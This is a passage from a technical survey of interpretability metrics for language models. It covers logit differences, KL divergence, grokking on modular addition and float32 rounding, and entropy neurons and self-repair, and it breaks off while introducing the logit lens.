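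*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) uses the log-odds between two sets of tokens to study moral judgments in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each prompt describes an action and asks whether it is acceptable. One set contains "Acceptable" and "Yes", and the other contains "Unacceptable" and "No", each with and without a capital letter. Pooling these variants keeps the score the same when a model switches from "No" to "no". Shi calls the result a logit difference, but with four tokens in each set it has the curvature described above.

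Shi's reason is that the models' answers were close to all-or-nothing. On 59% of the benchmark examples, "Acceptable" had a probability below 0.1, where Shi expected changes in probability to be negligible. This is true far below 0.1 but not near it. If the two sets share all the probability, adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.45. When Shi steered Qwen2.5-7B, the average log-odds moved by between 0.6 and 2.9 nats, depending on the type of question, while accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%. The shift was measurable in log-odds even though it usually did not change the model's answer.

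### Scoring the whole output distribution

All these scores require someone to decide which tokens count as right and wrong. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by comparing two complete distributions. For an original distribution $P$ and an altered one $Q$, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\big[\log P(t) - \log Q(t)\big]$$

This is the average loss in log probability, with each token weighted by its original probability. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

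In activation patching, Zhang and Nanda measure how much closer a patch brings the output to the clean run. They subtract the patched run's divergence from the corrupted run's. The terms in $\log P_{\text{clean}}$ cancel, which leaves

$$\text{effect} = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\big[\log P_{\text{patched}}(t) - \log P_{\text{corrupted}}(t)\big]$$

The effect is therefore the average change in log probability over the tokens that the clean run predicts. If the clean run is certain of one token, the effect equals the change in that token's log probability. On the greater-than task, this score identified the four heads that are in the known circuit and were also found using the summed logits, plus head 10.7, which had a negative effect.

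KL divergence does not show which answers gained probability and which lost it. Suppose a valid and an invalid ending each have a probability of 0.5. A change to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.087 nats whichever of the two gains. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection, and Hanna and colleagues similarly find KL divergence harder to interpret and less targeted at the task. KL divergence also increases when probability moves between valid answers. If "40" and "45" are both valid and swap probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.44 nats, but the probability difference does not change. Because each token's term is weighted by its original probability under $P$, a token that was very unlikely contributes little through its own term, however much its logit changes.

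Rounding can also make KL divergence infinite. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that this happened with Pythia-160M, where some probabilities were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The paper therefore left KL divergence out of its main results, though the metric led to similar conclusions. Computing each log probability as the logit minus the log normaliser, without calculating the probability first, should avoid the problem.

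Researchers use another average of log probabilities to test sparse autoencoders. These are networks that approximate a model's activation as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary, where each vector represents a feature. The test replaces the real activation with the approximation and measures the model's cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. For comparison, the researcher also measures the loss with the activation removed, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Loss recovered is then

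$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{approximated}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $L$ is the negative log probability of the actual next token, averaged over the text. A value of 1 means the approximation leaves the average loss unchanged, and 0 means it is no better than removing the activation.

Loss recovered depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats and the approximation raises it to 3.2. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 10, loss recovered is 97%. If replacing it with the average activation gives a loss of 4, loss recovered is 80% for the same autoencoder. In both cases, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token has fallen by 18%, which is easy to overlook when loss recovered is 97%.

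Averaging over text also lets gains and losses cancel. If the approximation lowers the log probability of the next token by 0.5 at half the positions and raises it by 0.5 at the other half, the average loss doesn't change and loss recovered is 100%, although the model's predictions have changed everywhere. KL divergence would show this, since it is positive wherever the distribution changes, so the changes can't cancel. But the average KL divergence can still be small when an autoencoder badly damages a behaviour that appears in only a few places in the text.

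## Small networks that learn modular addition: structure and rounding error

A network trained only on arithmetic is easier to study than GPT-2 small, which learned to compare years as a by-product of training on ordinary text. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and found a short formula for its logits. Totals wrap round to 0 after 112, as hours on a clock wrap round after 12, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The trained network's errors are so small that ordinary computer arithmetic can round them to zero, which affects both how researchers measure these networks and how the networks learn.

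### A late jump in accuracy

The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It has no final normalisation, so its logits are exactly linear in the residual stream. Each question is the two numbers and an equals sign, and the network outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

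The network soon answered every training question correctly, but its accuracy on unseen test questions stayed low until it had been through the training questions about 10,000 times. Test accuracy then rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. In these experiments, grokking required some form of regularisation, such as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step.

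### Waves in the logits

For the question $a + b$, the logit of each answer $c$ is close to a weighted sum of five cosines:

$$\text{logit}_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

The frequency $k$ is the number of times the wave repeats as $c$ runs through the 113 answers, and $\alpha_k$ is the wave's weight. Every wave peaks at the right answer, where $a + b - c$ is 0 or 113. Networks that started from different random weights used different frequencies, usually three to five each.

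A trigonometric identity explains how an unembedding can produce these waves. Writing $w_k$ for $2\pi k / 113$,

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

The right-hand side is a dot product. The attention heads and MLP compute the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$ from the question, and the output weights for answer $c$ supply the cosine and sine of $w_k c$. The waves add up in the logits, like the contributions of the parallel circuits discussed earlier.

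One frequency would not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores removes the near tie. An answer that is off by 16 still scores 1.955 out of 2 on these two frequencies, but adding frequency 52 lowers its total by 0.65.

### What the softmax hides

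To see what happens to the waves in the softmax, suppose a network adds modulo 7 using two waves, with frequencies 1 and 2 and a weight of 10 each. The right answer to 5 + 4 is 2.

| Answer | First wave | Second wave | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | −9.0 | −11.2 | 0.00000000000003 |
| 1 | 6.2 | −2.2 | 4.0 | 0.0000001 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0.9999998 |
| 3 | 6.2 | −2.2 | 4.0 | 0.0000001 |
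| 4 | −2.2 | −9.0 | −11.2 | 0.00000000000003 |
| 5 | −9.0 | 6.2 | −2.8 | 0.0000000001 |
| 6 | −9.0 | 6.2 | −2.8 | 0.0000000001 |

The logits rise and fall symmetrically around the right answer, and a researcher could recover both waves from them. On a graph, the probabilities would look like a single spike and six zeros. Log probabilities would keep the pattern, because here they equal the logits minus 20, to within about 0.0000002.

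The loss shows each wave's importance much more clearly than the probability does. Removing the second wave lowers the probability of the right answer only to 0.956, but it raises the loss about 200,000-fold, from 0.0000002 to 0.045.

### How well the formula fits

Nanda and colleagues fitted the five weights to the network's logits for every question, about 1.4 million numbers. The formula explained 95% of the variance in these logits. When they replaced the logits with the formula's values, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the logits that the formula left out had been making the predictions slightly worse.

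When the loss falls from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.99999976 to 0.99999995, and accuracy doesn't change. The improvement is easier to see in the log-odds of the right answer against all the others combined, which rise from 15.2 to 16.9.

They also used a Fourier transform, which splits a set of numbers into waves, to remove chosen frequencies from the logits. In four further networks, removing the main frequencies raised the test loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11. Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of only 4.7, so the remaining logits strongly favoured wrong answers. When they instead removed all the other frequencies, the loss fell to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

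Applying these tests during training showed that the jump in test accuracy was less sudden than it looked. From about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training questions), removing the main frequencies made the network's answers to those questions increasingly worse, so the network was coming to rely on the waves thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues place the jump in a later stage, starting around epoch 9,400, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

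The formula may not describe every network that learns this task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites later work that found networks can also learn other algorithms for it, sometimes several in parallel. Nanda warned in comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier write-up of the research, that the Fourier techniques are specific to modular addition. He also warned that grokking is fragile, because slightly more or less training data can make it disappear.

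### How a small loss becomes zero

Computers often store numbers in a 32-bit format called float32, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, so the gap between neighboring numbers grows with their size. Float32 can store 0.00000004 accurately, but the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. Adding less than half of that gap to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1.

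Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one has a logit 17 higher than the other. Its probability is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-17}}$$

Half the gap between 1 and the next larger number the computer can represent is about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. The exponential is smaller, about 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, so the denominator rounds to 1, the probability becomes exactly 1 and its logarithm becomes 0. The slope of the loss with respect to the right answer's logit, $P - 1$, also becomes 0. The true loss is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ and the true slope is −4.1 × 10⁻⁸. The computer would also return zero for both if the lead were 50.

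In float32, the usual calculation rounds the loss to zero whenever the log-odds exceed about 16.6, because $e^{-16.6}$ is roughly half the gap between 1 and the next larger number. Nanda and colleagues' network was close to this limit. The smallest loss above zero that the calculation can return for one question is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice the average of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ that they reported for the formula. They avoided the problem by calculating the loss in a 64-bit format.

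Very small probabilities cause a different problem, called underflow. Float32 can store numbers down to about 10⁻³⁸ at full precision, and it rounds numbers far below that to 0. If one token's logit is 110 lower than another's, its probability is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which float32 rounds to 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Underflow caused the infinite KL divergences in Pythia-160M.

### The log-sum-exp method

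Exponentials can also be too large to store. In float32, $e^{89}$ already exceeds the largest possible number, so a program that exponentiates raw logits can fail even when the probabilities are unremarkable. The standard remedy is the log-sum-exp method. Let $M$ be the largest logit. Taking $e^M$ out of the sum gives

$$\log \sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s} = \log\left(e^M \sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s - M}\right) = M + \log \sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s - M}$$

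The largest exponent is now 0, so no exponential overflows. For the token whose logit is 110 below the largest, subtracting this log normaliser from the logit gives a log probability of −110 instead of minus infinity.

The method does not rescue the small loss. With a lead of 17, the sum is still 1 plus 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, which rounds to 1. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, make this point about the standard formula. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, solve the problem by leaving the right answer's term out of the sum. Let $s$ be the sum for the other answers only:

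$$s = \sum_{j \ne t} e^{\text{logit}_j - \text{logit}_t}, \qquad \text{loss} = \log(1 + s)$$

Numerical libraries have a function, usually called log1p, that calculates $\log(1 + s)$ accurately without first rounding $1 + s$. For small $s$, the result is very close to $s$, which float32 can store accurately. The table compares the two methods when there are two possible answers.

| Lead in logits | True loss | Standard log-sum-exp | With log1p |
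|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.540 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.542 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.540 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16 | 1.125 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.192 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.125 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 17 | 4.14 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 4.14 × 10⁻⁸ |

The standard method already gives a result 6% too high at a lead of 16, because the sum rounds up to the next available number above 1.

Subtracting two nearly equal probabilities loses precision in a similar way. Barron and colleagues started with logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowered the first by 10⁻⁷ and raised the second by the same amount. The second probability should have risen by 4.1 × 10⁻⁸. Subtracting the old probabilities from the new ones in float32 gave a rise of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the change in the third probability had the wrong sign. Calculating the changes directly from the differences in logits gave the right values.

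### When rounding stops a network learning

Prieto and colleagues argue that rounding explains why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. Once a network answers every training question correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by multiplying all its logits by the same factor. In the modulo 7 example, raising both weights from 10 to 12 leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged but reduces the true loss from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.3 × 10⁻⁹. With the weights at 12, the standard calculation in float32 would return zero.

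Prieto and colleagues call such changes naïve loss minimisation, and the rounding that eventually follows softmax collapse. In many networks, scaling up the weights scales up the logits, so the gradient can point largely along the existing weights. They measured this in small transformers and MLP networks. After the networks had fitted their training data, the cosine similarity between the weight updates and the direction that only scales the logits rose as high as 0.9 in the output layers. (A value of 1 would mean that the directions were identical.)

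To test the link with grokking, the researchers trained MLP networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and counted the training questions whose loss had collapsed. Test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began. The collapse began earlier in float32 than in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, and earlier still in a 16-bit format. With 40% of the questions as training data, it began before test accuracy had improved at all, even in float64. In a separate experiment, the researchers deliberately set the right answer's slope to zero, and learning stopped in much the same way. This is good evidence that the missing slope was enough to stop learning, whatever else was happening in those networks.

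A slope of 4 × 10⁻⁸ can matter in these experiments because they often used Adam or AdamW. These training methods divide each weight's slope by its recent typical size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. A steady slope of 4 × 10⁻⁸ therefore produces about 80% of a full-sized step, while a slope of zero produces none.

### Remedies

Prieto and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

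$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1 - x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

For two answers with logits of 8.5 and −8.5, softmax gives the first a probability of 1 in float32, while StableMax gives it 0.989. With StableMax, networks grokked without weight decay on modular addition and other standard tasks, even though their weights grew substantially. However, StableMax makes logits harder to interpret, because adding a constant to every logit changes the probabilities and the logit difference no longer equals the log-odds. In this example, the logit difference is 17 but the log-odds are 4.5.

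The second remedy, ⊥Grad, changes the training method by removing the part of the gradient that points along the current weights at each step. Networks trained this way generalised without the long delay, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Prieto and colleagues suggest that weight decay works for a related reason, since it pulls the weights back along the same direction. Their analysis covers networks in which scaling the weights scales the logits, at least approximately. They leave a full treatment of networks with residual connections and bias terms to future work.

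Barron and colleagues' log1p method keeps the ordinary softmax and corrects only the arithmetic. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 31 with weight decay. In float32, average test accuracy was 94.3% with the standard loss and 100% with the corrected one. StableMax reached 97.3%, and the right answer's lead in logits grew into the thousands. On a harder task without weight decay, a network trained with the standard loss reached 61% test accuracy, then suddenly fell to 23%, while one trained with the corrected loss kept improving to 85%.

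The failure was a slingshot, a sudden rise in the loss late in training. After collapse, the right answer's slope is zero but the wrong answers' slopes are not, so the slopes no longer add to zero as they should. *Grokking or Glitching?* also traces slingshots to this imbalance, which makes the output weights drift. Nanda and colleagues had earlier produced slingshots on purpose by lowering the precision of the loss. Many of their networks grokked without slingshots, so grokking doesn't require them when there is weight decay.

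Rounding can also create a late jump that would not otherwise occur. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) describes a network whose weights the researchers kept unusually large. The network grokked after about 25,000 steps in float32, with collapse in 31% of cases, but had not grokked after 60,000 steps in float64. A researcher who used only float32 could have mistaken the effect of rounding error for a fact about how networks learn.

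These networks are extreme cases, because they are trained on the same few thousand questions thousands of times and each question has only one correct answer. Barron and colleagues note that such large leads are uncommon in large-scale training. But the same arithmetic applies to any token a language model predicts with near certainty. A zero slope is also a problem for methods that use gradients to assign credit to inputs or training data.

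### Precision lost before the softmax

Calculating the log probability carefully cannot help if the logits have already been rounded. Researchers often run large language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. The table shows the log-odds above which the standard calculation returns a probability of exactly 1, and the gaps between neighbouring values a logit can take from 16 to 32.

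| Format | Significant binary digits | Log-odds limit | Gap between logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.125 |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 | 0.016 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 | 0.000002 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 | 0.000000000000004 |

Suppose two tokens have logits of 20.05 and 20.01. In bfloat16 both become 20, so their difference of 0.04 disappears. If a patch then raises the first logit to 20.07, that logit rounds to 20.125, so an effect of 0.02 appears as 0.125. That error is large compared with many of the effects researchers want to measure. In Qwen3-4B, for example, Gao and Gao found no single head that contributed more than 0.2 nats.

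Converting the rounded logits to float32 does not recover the lost digits, and neither does using log-sum-exp or log1p. A researcher who needs small logit differences can convert the final residual stream and the unembedding to float32 before multiplying them. Another option is to subtract one token's unembedding vector from the other's, then take the dot product with the final residual stream. The result is small, and even bfloat16 has gaps of only about 0.0002 between values near 0.04. Neither approach removes the rounding errors from earlier layers, which are already in the residual stream.

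## Neurons that change confidence without favouring any word

Direct logit attribution holds the divisor in the final normalisation fixed, so it misses any effect a component has by changing that divisor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons that act mainly in this way. These neurons add almost nothing to the difference between any two tokens' logits, but they make the model more or less confident in its prediction.

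### Writing where the unembedding barely reads

Earlier researchers had noticed a few neurons in GPT-2's last layer with unusually large output weights that had little direct effect on the logits. Weight decay would probably have shrunk these weights if the neurons did nothing useful. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they affect the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability:

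$$H = -\sum_t P(t) \log P(t)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has the same probability.

Stolfo and colleagues picked out six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small by looking for large output weights whose effect varied little from one token's logit to another's. They then applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding, which finds perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the unembedding stretches each one. GPT-2 small has 768 such directions, and the unembedding shrinks about a dozen of them almost to nothing. All six neurons write almost entirely along those directions.

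A vector in one of these directions still makes the residual stream longer, which raises the divisor in the final normalisation. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, so that the first has a probability of 0.87. If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to 0.67. The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats, but the ranking doesn't change. (With RMSNorm, every logit halves exactly. LayerNorm adds a learned shift after the division, and that part of each logit doesn't shrink.)

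Direct logit attribution assigns this neuron a contribution of zero. Its effect appears only in the contributions of the other components, which all halve because they share the larger divisor.

Doubling the divisor would require adding a perpendicular vector about 1.7 times as long as the rest of the residual stream. A vector half as long as the rest would raise the divisor by 12% and lower the first token's probability from 0.87 to 0.84.

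### Isolating the effect of the normalisation

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average over a sample of text and measured the absolute change in loss. They then repeated the measurement with the divisor frozen at its original value, so any effect that disappeared must have depended on the change in the divisor. Freezing made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but it removed much of the effect for the six entropy neurons, and most of it for some of them.

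The pattern also appeared in other models, all released by early 2024 and none with more than about seven billion parameters. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Training methods may explain some of this variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M, one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In the dropout version, the unembedding shrank its weakest directions even further, which would let entropy neurons use those directions with less direct effect on the logits.

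### Why a model might lower its own confidence

The training loss may explain why such neurons are useful. In the example, halving the logits raises the loss by 0.26 nats if the first token is correct, but lowers it by 0.74 nats if the second is correct and by 1.74 if the third is. A model that is often too confident can therefore lower its average loss by shrinking all its logits.

Entropy neuron 2378, in the last layer of GPT-2 small, has this effect. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose on some it had predicted confidently but wrongly. In one text, the model wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting spike in the loss.

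Neuron 2378 is also active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. On the second pass, the model could copy from the first, and its entropy fell sharply. When they capped the neuron at its average activation from the first pass, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%.

Induction heads do this kind of copying by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the logit of the token that followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues forced three induction heads to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's activity fell almost to its level before the repetition. The induction heads therefore also activate a neuron that shrinks all the logits. Direct logit attribution would attribute only the increase in the copied token's logit to the heads.

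### Neurons that follow word frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change the logits directly. Each of these neurons adds to every token's logit an amount roughly proportional to the logarithm of that token's frequency in the training text. When a model has little information about the next token, these frequencies are a sensible prediction. In Pythia-410M, the output distribution tended to be closer to them when its entropy was higher (the correlation between entropy and the KL divergence from the token frequencies was −0.63).

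To isolate this effect, the researchers removed a neuron while holding constant the part of the logits that follows log frequency. Holding that part constant eliminated about 60% of the effect of some neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B.

One of these neurons in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, yet this brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies and increases its entropy. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

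Whether a logit difference detects a token frequency neuron depends on which tokens the researcher compares. Suppose a neuron adds 0.1 times each token's log frequency to its logit. It doesn't change the logit difference between two equally common names, but if "the" is 50,000 times as common as "Colosseum", it changes the difference between them by 1.1 nats.

### What a fixed divisor leaves out

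A component's direct contribution only approximates the effect of removing it, because the removal also changes the divisor. The size of the error follows from a formula in the paper by Chlenski and colleagues. Let $L$ be the original logit difference, $h$ the final residual stream, $\sigma$ the divisor, and $w$ the direction that separates the two tokens, including the learned scale. Primes mark the values after a change to the model or the prompt. For RMSNorm,

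$$L' - L = \underbrace{\frac{(h' - h) \cdot w}{\sigma}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{L'\left(1 - \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right)}_{\text{rescaling}}$$

Direct logit attribution measures only the direct term. The rescaling term is large when the change alters the length of the residual stream a lot, or when the model strongly prefers one of the tokens. It is zero if the two tokens end up with equal logits. In the example, removing the entropy neuron halves the divisor and raises the difference between the first two logits from 1 to 2. The direct term is 0 and the rescaling term is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, so the whole change comes from rescaling.

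Chlenski and colleagues found that the rescaling term was usually small. They gave Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models a passage with a true-or-false question about it, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured the change in the log-odds of "true". The rescaling term was between 6.0% and 16.2% of the size of the direct term, and the two had opposite signs in about half the cases. This is reassuring for changes to a prompt, but deleting a sentence alters many components at once, so the result doesn't rule out large errors for a single neuron or head.

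Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, found that normalisation mattered more in VideoMamba models, which classify actions in video clips and process the frames with a recurrent scan instead of attention. The final step is similar to a language model's, with a normalisation followed by a dot product for each class.

Making the residual stream longer without changing its direction leaves the class's logit unchanged because of the normalisation. The logit is therefore insensitive to the part of $w$ that lies along the residual stream. In these models, that part was 32% to 44% of the length of $w$, and it grows with the size of the logit. Ordinary attribution uses the whole of $w$, so it credits a patch of video that only lengthens the residual stream.

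These percentages describe the geometry of the final step, while Chlenski and colleagues' percentages describe how far the log-odds moved after an edit, so both can be correct. A large insensitive part causes errors only for components whose output points along the residual stream, and deleting a sentence may hardly change the stream's length.

Dropping the insensitive part of $w$ is also not enough to correct the problem. When Trędowicz and colleagues did that, the contributions added up to only 24% to 35% of their usual total. The remaining direction gives the logit's slope at the end of the network, but a typical layer changes the residual stream by about a quarter of the stream's length, which is too large a change for a single slope to describe accurately. When they instead averaged the slope over each layer's change, the layers' contributions added up almost exactly to the total change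 in the logit. The resulting maps were moderately better at identifying the parts of a video that affected the classification. On one dataset, the main score rose from 0.414 to 0.452.

### Self-repair

Removing a component can also change what later components do. In many models, these changes restore part of the lost logit, an effect researchers call self-repair. An early example is the backup heads in the IOI task, which take over when the name movers are removed.

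In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they calculated its direct contribution to the top token's logit, holding the divisor fixed, and compared this with how much the logit fell when they replaced the layer's output.

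They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts the drop was smaller, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers. In the examples they examined closely, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top token, lowered it less after the attention layer was replaced.

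These changes can combine. For example, suppose a head contributes 2 nats to a logit difference of 4. Removing the head makes an MLP that partly cancels it less active, makes a backup head more active, and lowers the divisor by 5%.

| Source | With the head | Without the head |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 |
| Cancelling MLP | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Backup head | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Everything else | 2.7 | 2.7 |
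| Sum, using the original divisor | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Actual logit difference | 4.0 | 3.26 |

The head directly contributes 2 nats in the original run, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.74. A researcher who treated these measurements as interchangeable would underestimate the head's original contribution if they used the removal result, or overestimate the effect of removing it if they used the direct contribution.

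### How much repair comes from normalisation

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual heads on ordinary text instead of one type of prompt. In Pythia-1B, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token over a million tokens. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

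Researchers found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases, removing a head that had been raising a token's logit made that logit even higher.

Even heads in the last layer of the Pythia models showed self-repair. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in these models, so no other component comes after a last-layer head, and only the final normalisation can compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda derived a formula for this, which is the earlier split rearranged. With $D$ for the change in the head's direct contribution,

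$$L' - L = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) L + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} D$$

In this case $L$ is the correct token's logit, measured relative to the average over the vocabulary. A head that raises this logit often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream and reduce the divisor. If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the old divisor is 1.02 times the new one, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, removing the head raises the logit by 0.07.

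Rushing and Nanda studied one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average, and on all of them when they set it to zero. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Most of the rest must come from changes in later components, such as a small set of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output.

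In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the logit difference between the "true" and "false" answers. The researchers gradually moved these neurons' activations from their normal values to their values for the opposite kind of statement, and measured how later components responded. Normalisation accounted for no more than 4.5% of the responses they checked.

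Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap between 30% and 4.5%. Setting a neuron to a value it takes for a nearly identical statement probably changes the length of the residual stream less than replacing a whole head's output does. The rescaling term grows with the score, and a token's logit relative to the vocabulary average is often larger than its lead over a plausible rival. Ahmad and colleagues also measured the responses of selected later components, not the total repair of the output.

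They argue that much of what looks like repair is already present before anything is removed. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded to the original neurons' signal roughly in proportion to its strength, and 52 of those opposed it. An opposing component subtracts from the answer in a normal run and subtracts less when the signal weakens, which can look like repair. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test also responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and all seven opposed it.

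This explanation may not cover every backup head. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The combined response of the backup heads grew, and by the tenth removal, heads that normally suppress the predicted token had almost stopped doing so. But blocking only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so those backup heads must respond partly to changes that reach them through other components.

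### Measuring confidence

An entropy neuron shrinks the gap between any two unequal logits, so a logit difference can reveal a change in confidence. But the difference can't show whether the gap shrank because the model has less evidence for one answer or because it scaled down all its logits. The table shows three changes to the logits from the earlier example.

| Change | Logits | First minus second | Log P(first) | P(first) | Entropy |
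|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 0 | 2 | −0.14 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Halve all three | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | −0.41 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Lower the first by 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 1 | −0.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Raise the third by 2 | 4, 2, 2 | 2 | −0.24 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Halving all the logits and lowering only the first token's logit can give the same logit difference between the first two tokens but different entropies. Raising a third token's logit leaves that difference unchanged but makes the first token less likely. A researcher studying confidence therefore needs log probability or entropy as well as the logit difference. The researcher can identify rescaling by comparing logit differences across several pairs of tokens, because rescaling multiplies every difference by the same factor.

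A model is well calibrated if tokens to which it gives a probability of, say, 70% turn out to be correct about 70% of the time. Neither log probability nor entropy measures this. Suppose that, over many prompts like the one in the example, the first token is correct 67% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9%. The original logits are then overconfident and give an average loss of 0.98 nats. Halving them brings the probabilities very close to these frequencies and lowers the loss to 0.83 nats, while accuracy stays at 67%.

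## Dividing up a probability instead of a logit: two studies from 2026

When a model samples from its output without adjustment, users see a token with a probability of 0.3 three times in ten, whatever logits produced it. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with a probability of 0.3, and its developer wants to know how much of that 0.3 comes from each part of the model. A list of logit contributions doesn't show this, because the same contribution can change the probability by very different amounts.

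Two studies from 2026 divide up the probability itself. *IG-Lens* (Duc Anh Nguyen, 2026) gives each layer of a model a share of the final probability. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Giang Nguyen, 2026) divides a probability among the tokens of the prompt and compares the result with those from dividing a logit or a log probability. Both use a method called Integrated Gradients, and *IG-Lens* also uses the logit lens.

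### Reading a prediction partway through the model

The logit lens applies a model's final steps early. It takes the residual stream after layer $l$, written $h^{(l)}$, and puts it through the final normalisation, the unembedding $U$ and the softmax as if no layers remained:

$$P^{(l)}(t) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(h^{(l)})\,U\big)_t$$

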